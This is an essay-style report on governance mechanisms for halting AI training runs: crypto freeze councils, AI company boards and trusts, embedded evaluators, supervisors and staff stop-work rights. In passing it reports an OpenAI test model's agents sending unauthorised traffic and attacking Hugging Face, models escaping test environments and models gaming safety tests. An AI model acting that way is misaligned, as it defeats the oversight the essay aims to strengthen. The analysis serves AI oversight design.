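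When Binance asked in November for the return of its own funds, it tried to prevent such disputes. It offered unlimited cover for the legal costs and losses of the council members and the network's main organisations, 蕃新聞 reports. By early December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, above the 150 million quorum, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

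Seat holders in an AI arrangement would face similar lawsuits, from a laboratory after a false stop or from victims after a missed one. Without protection, their cautious choice may be to do nothing. The protection shouldn't come from a party that wants a particular outcome. Binance offered to insure the people who had frozen the money it was asking for, which did no obvious harm because the token holders made the decision. It would be much more worrying if a laboratory insured the people voting on its own run. A common fund could cover seat holders who acted in good faith, however they voted.

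### Making the button expensive

MakerDAO, which issues a dollar-linked token called dai, had an emergency-shutdown module that worked without a council. Anyone could deposit MKR, the system's voting token, and once the deposits reached a threshold, the whole system would close permanently and let users claim the assets behind their dai. The threshold was 50,000 MKR when the module launched in 2019, about 5 percent of the supply, and later votes raised it. The module destroyed the deposits, so triggering a shutdown would cost the depositors millions of dollars.

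That price discourages pranks and sabotage. It also makes the volunteer's dilemma worse, because a few holders pay for a shutdown that protects everybody. After a market crash in March 2020 left MakerDAO several million dollars short, its community discussed a shutdown but chose to raise money by selling new MKR. Nobody appears to have used the module in an emergency. There may never have been a good enough reason, or the price may have been too high, but we can't tell which from the record.

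For AI, a smaller penalty afterwards would make more sense than a payment in advance. A party that started a hold without reasonable grounds could lose the power to start another for some months, but would lose nothing for an honest mistake.

### What changes when machines don't obey

In October, a council took four hours to learn of a theft, prepare the code and collect nine signatures for a freeze. Enforcement took almost no time, because a blockchain carries out any instruction with valid signatures and the thief could not refuse. A quorum that ordered an AI laboratory to stop would still need somebody to end the job. BNB Chain is a closer comparison, since people had to switch off their own machines. But those validators had a strong reason to protect a currency they owned, whereas a data-centre operator loses money when a customer's run stops.

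Obeying signed instructions automatically is dangerous when someone can get a bad instruction signed. The Straits Times' *Gone in 20 minutes, how the biggest heist in crypto history unfolded* (2026) reports that the hackers targeted Binance's signing system. According to Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, they never stole the exchange's keys, and Binance's own systems signed every transaction they wrote. Binance was still investigating two days after the theft, so this account may need correcting. If it is right, even perfect protection of the keys would not have prevented the theft. Seats that automated their approvals, for instance to let a training run reload its checkpoints quickly, would be open to the same attack, because an intruder could get renewals signed without stealing any key shares.

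The councils also had easier decisions to make than a quorum overseeing AI would. Anyone could follow the stolen money on a public ledger, and almost everyone agreed that theft should be stopped. Evidence about a training run sits on the laboratory's servers, and experts may disagree about what it means. The blockchain record is therefore evidence that nine people can act together within hours once the facts are plain, but it provides very little evidence of how often a quorum would be right about an AI model.

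In both fields, a halt can miss some assets or copies. By Donnelly's count, the parties froze $2.84 billion of the stolen Binance money, but the attacker kept $3.33 billion in assets that no one can freeze, such as bitcoin. Even when most users agree to change a blockchain, others can keep running the old version. In June 2016 a hacker took about $50 million of ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's rules automatically held the money for about four weeks, and in July most of Ethereum's users switched to a new version of the ledger that returned it. A minority rejected the change and kept running the old ledger as Ethereum Classic, which still exists. They could do this without anyone's permission because they had a copy of the ledger and computers to run it. A laboratory that disagreed with a halt could similarly keep going with a saved checkpoint and a second data centre.

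## Can a company's board or trustees hold a veto that lasts?

The boards of AI companies can already overrule management. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. A majority of the directors can order a halt to a training run, refuse a release, or dismiss a chief executive who won't comply, and they don't need a new statute or a special chip to do so.

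The strength of a board's veto depends on what the directors know and who can replace them. Directors have a legal right to inspect the company's records, but most are part-time and see what management shows them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Stockholders normally elect the directors and can often remove them by a simple majority without giving a reason. If a board halts a profitable project, stockholders may therefore replace it with directors who will restart the project.

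The two companies have tried four ways of letting somebody other than management stop a model:

| Design | Example | Who chooses the members | Formal power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A board that can dismiss the chief executive | OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | The existing directors | Any decision, by majority vote |
| A committee that can delay a release | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Requiring safeguards, or halting a release |
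| An outside trust that appoints directors | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | None directly; it elects and removes most directors |
| A joint board with a commercial partner | Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | The two companies | Approving a release |

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board once looked almost impossible to overrule. The company was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors chose their own successors, so investors had no vote. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did and had no right to appeal it.

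OpenAI's staff forced the reversal of the board's decision to dismiss Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). They also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the staff's letter too. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors had lost their seats.

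The dismissal is only indirect evidence about halts, because the board removed a person and did not try to stop a model. The board's motives are also disputed. Gioino relays reports that safety concerns were part of the reason. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board, concluded in 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority.

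That finding makes the case more worrying for anyone designing a halt, because a lawful decision by the company's highest authority lasted less than a week. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and had offered to hire its staff, so the work could have continued there without the board. Staff can defeat a halt by leaving the laboratory, much as someone with a saved checkpoint can by running it elsewhere.

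Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it". Altman stayed, while the directors and many of the researchers most concerned about safety left. But the board may have caused part of the failure by giving the staff very little explanation and using the most drastic tool it had. A two-week hold on one project, with published reasons, would have given employees much less cause to revolt, though no laboratory's board has publicly tried this against its own management.

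### A committee that can delay a release

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member but left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, became its chair.

OpenAI has described the committee's power in several ways. Its *Update on safety and security practices* gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release. OpenAI (2025) later attributed this authority to the committee itself. Kolter told reporters that the committee could "request delays", according to SecurityWeek. The power to request a delay is weaker than the power to impose one, because management can decline a request.

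The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have challenged the change. Delaware issued a formal statement that it would not object, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In return the two offices obtained twenty commitments, including these:

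- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings. At least one other director had to be in the same position within a year.
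- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. It must give written approval before the company sells major assets, and must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal advocates that had opposed the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

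The committee is the only one of the four bodies with a public record of delaying models. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the testimony, points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted. The lack of pushback could mean management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays management will accept.

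The committee's power over training is less certain. The terms make it responsible for overseeing "model development and deployment", but they only spell out a power to halt releases. The attack on Hugging Face came from a model that OpenAI was still testing, so a veto over releases would not have prevented it. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee. When OpenAI paused training later that summer, it didn't say whether the committee had a part in the decision.

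The committee may also lack the means to find out for itself. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from before the restructuring and doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and EU rules. Breaching this second framework can bring penalties under California law, but it leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level.

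The membership is another weakness. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Both directors who joined in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. No second nonprofit-only director had appeared, and the deadline was about a month away.

Critics disagree about which error to expect from this arrangement, though both could be right at different times. Not For Private Gain warns that the people who should restrain the company may fail to stop it when necessary, because they also run it. Fried accepts that the present directors are unlikely to do anything drastic, but he worries that their successors might, since they would be no more constrained than the board was in 2023.

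The company cannot abolish the committee without breaking its commitments to the attorneys general. The nonprofit's directors could still weaken the committee by changing its members, and the attorneys general could agree to relax the terms. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to relax the terms before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders can't check whether the right would remain after the company goes public.

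### A trust that appoints the directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to put the public's interests ahead of profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this form leaves directors accountable only to stockholders. The company therefore created a five-seat trust whose trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a single Class T share, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

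In October 2026 the trust's four members were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

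The trust can't order a halt itself. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. If the directors refused to stop a dangerous training run, the trustees would have to replace some of them, and the new board would then have to give the order. This process could halt training as well as releases, because a board can stop either, but it's far too slow for responding to an alert about a model escaping its test environment.

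The trustees may also learn of a problem too late. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the company has to notify them before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That notice would help with a sale or a transfer of weights, but a training run can become dangerous without either.

The trust can lose its board majority if one of its seats is vacant. In early October the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust's appointees, but one of those four had been vacant since May. That left three trust appointees and three other directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have kept a training run going if the trust's appointees had voted to halt it and the other three directors had voted to continue. The trust had the power to fill the seat but had not yet done so.

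Critics of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have mainly complained that stockholders can overrule it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. As late as October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's governing provisions as undisclosed.

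Fried sees the stockholders' power as the best feature of the design. He calls it a "kill switch" and expects trustees who know they can lose their positions to push the company in a certain direction without going too far. That would prevent some false stops, but it would also discourage the trustees from insisting on a halt that costs investors a great deal, which is when an independent veto would matter most.

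The balance changed when Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders received one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. Employees received shares with votes only on limited matters. Public investors share the remaining 49.9 percent of the general vote, however many shares they buy.

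Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trust has more protection from Wall Street than Fried described in June, but less from the people who build the models. Anthropic's founders and employees would have a formal way to overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff had to threaten mass resignation to defeat the board in 2023.

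The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on a vote, the share follows the public's votes, according to Lichtenberg. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share lapses. Staggered terms make it harder for a new owner to replace the board quickly, so the trust could become stronger with time if nobody has removed it by amendment before then.

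There is no public record of the trust stopping anything. It was in place in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It may have exerted influence privately, through advice or its choice of directors, but outsiders can't judge from that how it would act under pressure.

### A joint board with a commercial partner

Microsoft and OpenAI created their Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review the most capable models before release. In principle, this was closer to shared power than any arrangement inside a single company, because a release had to satisfy both firms, but both expected to make money from the same releases.

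Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the joint board's approval. He said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that a small test had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it afterwards.

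Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

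Microsoft could go ahead with the test because it had the model and the servers. It was supposed to get approval first, but nothing in the machines checked for it. If hardware outside Microsoft's control had required a signed renewal, the approval requirement would have been enforced.

The two companies have published little about the joint board's voting rules, or about what happens if either company withdraws. The board's stated role covered releases but not training, and neither company has announced a case in which the board refused approval. The board also could not easily act against OpenAI's largest investor, because that investor was one of the two companies on it.

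### The case for board control

A board can act faster than most outsiders. It can meet by phone within hours, see confidential evidence without negotiating for access, and give orders that employees are used to following. It also understands the losses a halt would cause. A government or evaluator would need time to learn what the directors of a well-run laboratory already know.

Directors also have a legal duty to monitor serious risks. Since the *Caremark* case in 1996, Delaware courts have recognised that directors can be personally liable if they make no effort to do so or knowingly ignore warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court applied this duty to safety when it let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Meson (2026), in *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary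 Duty*, argues that a decision to build or deploy AI also triggers this duty.

However, the duty is a weak substitute for an outside vote. Bad faith is hard for plaintiffs to prove, and the usual claim is for harm to the company, not to the public, so a dangerous training run that makes the company richer might never lead to a successful claim. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that outside regulation remains essential when companies develop AI for profit, and warns against letting companies undermine it.

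A second layer of control also slows ordinary business. Fried told Gioino that needing the trust's support could "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving company. This objection is strongest against a body that must approve everything and much weaker against one that can only order a halt, because the company doesn't need that body's approval for ordinary business.

When several parties share the power to pause AI training runs and deployments, a laboratory's board should probably count as part of the laboratory. A committee or trust could count as a separate party only if the laboratory could not choose, pay or remove its members.

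### What better drafting could add

A parent company can get around directors whose seats are protected, as Unilever did at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the contract created independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule the parent to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. A boycott of Unilever followed, and seven American states sold holdings worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream there, against the directors' wishes.

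*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the case as a warning against letting self-appointed guardians override investors. But the case also shows that the contract failed to protect the directors' control, since they kept their seats while Unilever disposed of what they were supposed to control. The seats later proved vulnerable too, when Magnum, the new parent, declared that the board's chair no longer met the criteria for membership, according to CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben and Jerry's board* (2026).

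An AI company's charter would need to protect the weights, checkpoints and computing contracts as well as the veto holders' seats, so that management could not move a halted project to an affiliate. A neutral body, such as a court, should decide whether a member has become ineligible. A deputy named in advance could have filled Anthropic's empty seat.

Requiring a supermajority to remove guardians protects them less than it appears to if one group already holds most of the votes. Suppose abolishing a safety committee takes 75 percent of the votes and the founders hold 50.1 percent. They need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of everyone else's votes. At a 90 percent threshold, they would need about 80 percent of everyone else's votes.

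A veto is better protected if removing it requires separate majorities from different groups. According to loops, Anthropic's charter had this protection against one kind of change before the company's listing: converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required supermajorities of several classes and the trust's own consent. But veto holders whom nobody can remove without their consent could halt sound projects indefinitely, so they should serve fixed terms, and a court should be able to remove them for misconduct.

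In the cases involving OpenAI, the directors depended on management to tell them what was happening. To reduce that dependence, the company's monitoring system could automatically send serious alerts to the committee and the safety team at the same time. The committee would need its own technical staff to read them, and perhaps embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's). If the company failed to deliver a required report, a release should wait and a training run should pause briefly.

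A golden share carries a veto over listed decisions, however little of the company its holder owns. British governments kept such shares in several companies they privatised in the 1980s. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but reversed the decision after the government threatened to use its veto. This is evidence, though from outside AI, that a golden share can change a company's decision without a formal vote. Because a government can also use a golden share to protect local jobs, one over AI should cover only halts and the movement of halted models.

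A government that held the golden share alone could force an unwarranted halt. Anthropic's founders have shown how to avoid this by holding their single share through a company whose seven members vote on how to use it. A golden share could be held in the same way by a company whose members were an evaluator, a government and a staff representative, with two of the three needed to order a halt. The vote would be binding under corporate law, so the laboratory's management could not legally block it.

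The golden share's terms would have to cover mergers explicitly. In 1989 a Delaware court held that stockholders entitled to vote on changes to their class's rights had no vote when a merger made the change. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court held that stockholders did have a vote, because the charter in that case also covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Without similar wording, a laboratory could eliminate the golden share by merging with a subsidiary.

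Even a well-drafted share binds only the company that issued it. If management disobeyed, the share's holders would have to go to court while the training run continued. A charter also cannot prevent employees from resigning and resuming the work elsewhere, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do.

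## Can outside evaluators and staff hold part of the power?

By December 2026, Anthropic had outside evaluators working in its offices, and OpenAI had signed agreements to admit some too. Their announced role is to inspect and report, and does not include ordering a halt. Employees may see a problem before evaluators do, but their employer can dismiss them. Either group could hold some of the votes on whether to pause, though a vote would do little unless its holders had access, expertise, time, independent pay and protection from dismissal.

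### What a seat holder needs

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss dangers that depend on the company's procedures, such as internal uses of a model that its monitors don't cover. Evaluators need to see a training run to have a basis for voting on whether to pause it.

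However, access doesn't guarantee a reliable judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a safety test because it learned in training to game such tests. Two competent evaluators could therefore study the same logs and vote differently.

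Evaluators also need time. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR's best estimate was twice the earlier rate, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. A study that long would have outlasted the 54-day Llama 3 run. A vote on a halt usually depends on a narrower question, but evaluators can answer it quickly only if they already know the laboratory's systems.

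Even insiders can be slow to recognise a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

A more familiar problem is that a company may pay its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which gives it a second reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

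METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

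The last objection matters most if an evaluator has a vote, because a laboratory that can end the evaluator's access can remove that vote, while social ties might bias the evaluator's judgement.

### What the laboratories had put in place

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. Amodei did not list stopping a training run among their tasks.

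A team of six from METR had started work at Anthropic by mid-October. Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions. That is an improvement on the terms for Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic could have blocked or redacted, though it did neither.

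Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted evidence.

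A redacted report may be a reasonable way to inform the public, but it would be a poor way to inform the other seat holders. If METR had seen the full evidence and a government had seen only the redacted report, the government would have to rely on METR's judgment, and its vote would add little protection against a mistake by METR. The other seat holders would need to see the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality.

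Sam Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Critics found the access much narrower than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise.

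| Evaluator | Laboratory | Announced work | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments | Six people |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Simulated attacks, and tests of alignment and safeguards | At least $1 billion expected from each company over five years |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
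| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One selected run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated |

Under Apollo Research's access agreement, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to explain its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

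If OpenAI's four assessors each had a vote, perhaps only one would have seen the evidence relevant to a given alert, because each studies a different part of the company's work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for over $5 billion. METR works with both laboratories, so a flaw in its methods could cause the same mistake at each.

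The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay, which is shorter than the Llama 3 training run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for escalating concerns. The escalation route matters more for a halt, because a quarterly report would come too late to stop a model that is escaping its test environment.

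In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed making embedded evaluators one of five principles of a future law. A law could prevent laboratories from ending the evaluators' access, but it would still have to specify whether the evaluators may stop a training run or deployment.

### A supervisor who can stop a run

Rosenbacke and colleagues regard an evaluator without that power as an auditor. They would turn the evaluator into a supervisor, paid from the common fund described earlier. A worried supervisor would first approach a named senior person at the laboratory, then its board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If nobody resolved the problem, a person whom the laboratory could not dismiss could stop any of the following:

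- the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing;
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability;
- the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment).

If the list is published in advance, the laboratory knows what it is agreeing to and will find it harder to dispute the supervisor's authority during a crisis. But the list should also include continuing a run and restarting one from a checkpoint. In the invented case, the laboratory is already five weeks into its run when the model tries to reach an outside machine. A power over starting runs would come too late, and the rule about agents might not clearly cover a failed attempt.

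The ladder could also be too slow. If the laboratory's senior manager, its board and the independent body each had 24 hours, a stop might take three days. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that a later contract include a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend.

The supervisor would still have too much power for a shared arrangement. They could force a short stop alone, and they could also block one by doing nothing, because nobody else outside the laboratory could order a stop under the proposal.

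Two changes would turn this into a quorum. First, a second evaluator and a staff representative should also be able to start a hold, so that one can begin even if the supervisor stays silent. Second, several voters, each with access to the evidence, should decide whether to extend the hold. These voters could come from the independent body, for which Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest five to seven members, none from a laboratory under review. If three of five members had to approve an extension, no two could force or block one.

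Some of the proposed body's rules already suit this role. Members would serve three-year terms, only a majority of the other members could remove one, and no contributor could provide more than 20 percent of the funding. But the body would only judge whether laboratories had answered questions about who controls their systems. It would not inspect models and could not halt training runs or deployments. To vote on halts, it would need a new mandate and its own technical staff.

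Rosenbacke and colleagues propose doing this in stages. A laboratory could begin by publishing who holds each power and who can override them. The power to stop would be established first by contract and later by law, because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract or move the work to another country.

### How far does the comparison with banks go?

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan omits two things that make bank supervision work: funding from the state or an industry levy, and powers that range from sending a letter to withdrawing a bank's licence. Supervisors use the mild powers far more often than the severe ones, and the mild powers work partly because the bank knows that severe ones could follow.

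The collapse of Credit Suisse in March 2023 shows that having these powers is not enough. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had criticised the bank for years and used many of its powers, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues it never used the strongest. FINMA later reported that it had conducted 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points requiring action. After the collapse, it concluded that it needed stronger powers.

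FINMA may have had good reason to hesitate, since withdrawing such a large bank's licence could have caused the panic it wanted to prevent. Someone whose only power is to end a billion-dollar training run might hesitate for a similar reason. A 24-hour hold would be easier to use. Recording each decision not to act would at least make it visible when a long series of warnings had not led to a stop.

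The comparison with bank supervision is weakest on evidence. Bank supervisors can check a published ratio of capital to lending and step in when it falls below a set level. AI evaluators have no agreed measure like this, so a laboratory could dispute almost any trigger for a pause.

Banking offers a precedent for starting supervision without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's clearing house, which settled payments between its member banks, examined members when rumours spread and could expel those that failed the examination. Expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house. A laboratory that leaves a supervision contract loses much less, unless its cloud operator, insurers or customers insist on supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want all three to insist on it.

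### What could staff do?

On a Toyota production line, any worker who notices a fault can pull the andon cord to call a team leader. The line stops if they can't solve the problem before the car leaves that part of the line. A worker's unresolved concern therefore stops production by default, much as an unresolved alarm is meant to pause training at OpenAI.

American rules for offshore oil and gas give workers a similar right. Anyone may stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and colleagues must obey at once. A designated person on the facility then decides when work may resume and records the decision.

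These stop-work rights are a good model for a hold but not for a longer halt, because the company can lift the stop on its own. They also suit dangers that a worker can recognise immediately. At an AI laboratory with thousands of employees, letting anyone stop any run could cause many false stops, so the right might cover only the staff responsible for a run and its security.

Staff could elect a representative to vote on whether to extend the hold. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, staff elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Employees therefore have real influence but cannot outvote the owners. They mostly use that influence to protect jobs and working conditions, so their record is weak evidence of whether AI researchers would vote against a profitable project in order to protect the public.

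| Staff power | Can it stop a run? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-work right | Yes, immediately | Management can restart the run |
| Elected seat | Yes, with enough other votes | Voters may elect someone who will protect their shares |
| Whistleblower law | No | It protects reports, not votes |
| Mass resignation | Perhaps, if the company can't replace the staff | Staff can also use it to defeat a halt |

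Resignation is the hardest of these powers to use well. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". A single resignation brings publicity, but the training run continues and the company has one fewer internal critic. A mass walkout could stop the run, but the threat of one at OpenAI in 2023 helped reverse a decision by the board. The threat of a walkout will also weaken if AI does more of the work of building the next models, as Amodei says it is beginning to do.

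### Which protections are in force?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of leading AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The danger must involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel.

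SB 53 covers a narrow group. A pretraining engineer with no safety duties may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but not reports of dangerous but legal conduct. SB 53 probably doesn't apply to an evaluator employed by METR or Accenture, who is not the laboratory's employee. The EU's whistleblower rules are broader because they protect contractors as well as employees. They have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

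Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, CBS News reported, so a federal law for employees of public companies now also protects its staff if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. The law would help if the company misled investors about a danger, but not if it disclosed the danger and carried on.

All these laws protect people who report something, but an employee who votes for a halt or refuses to restart a job may not have reported anything. The agreement that creates a staff seat should therefore protect the vote itself. One model is the German works council, which represents staff in the workplace and whose members have special protection from dismissal during their term and for a year afterwards.

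### Shares, fear and leaks

Protection from dismissal doesn't remove a staff representative's financial interest. A representative with $2 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if a halt cut the share price by a tenth. Representatives could exchange their shares for a diversified fund before taking the seat, but the colleagues who elect them would still own company shares.

Companies can also use shares to keep employees silent. Journalists revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them, but employees can't know in advance whether a company will carry out such a threat.

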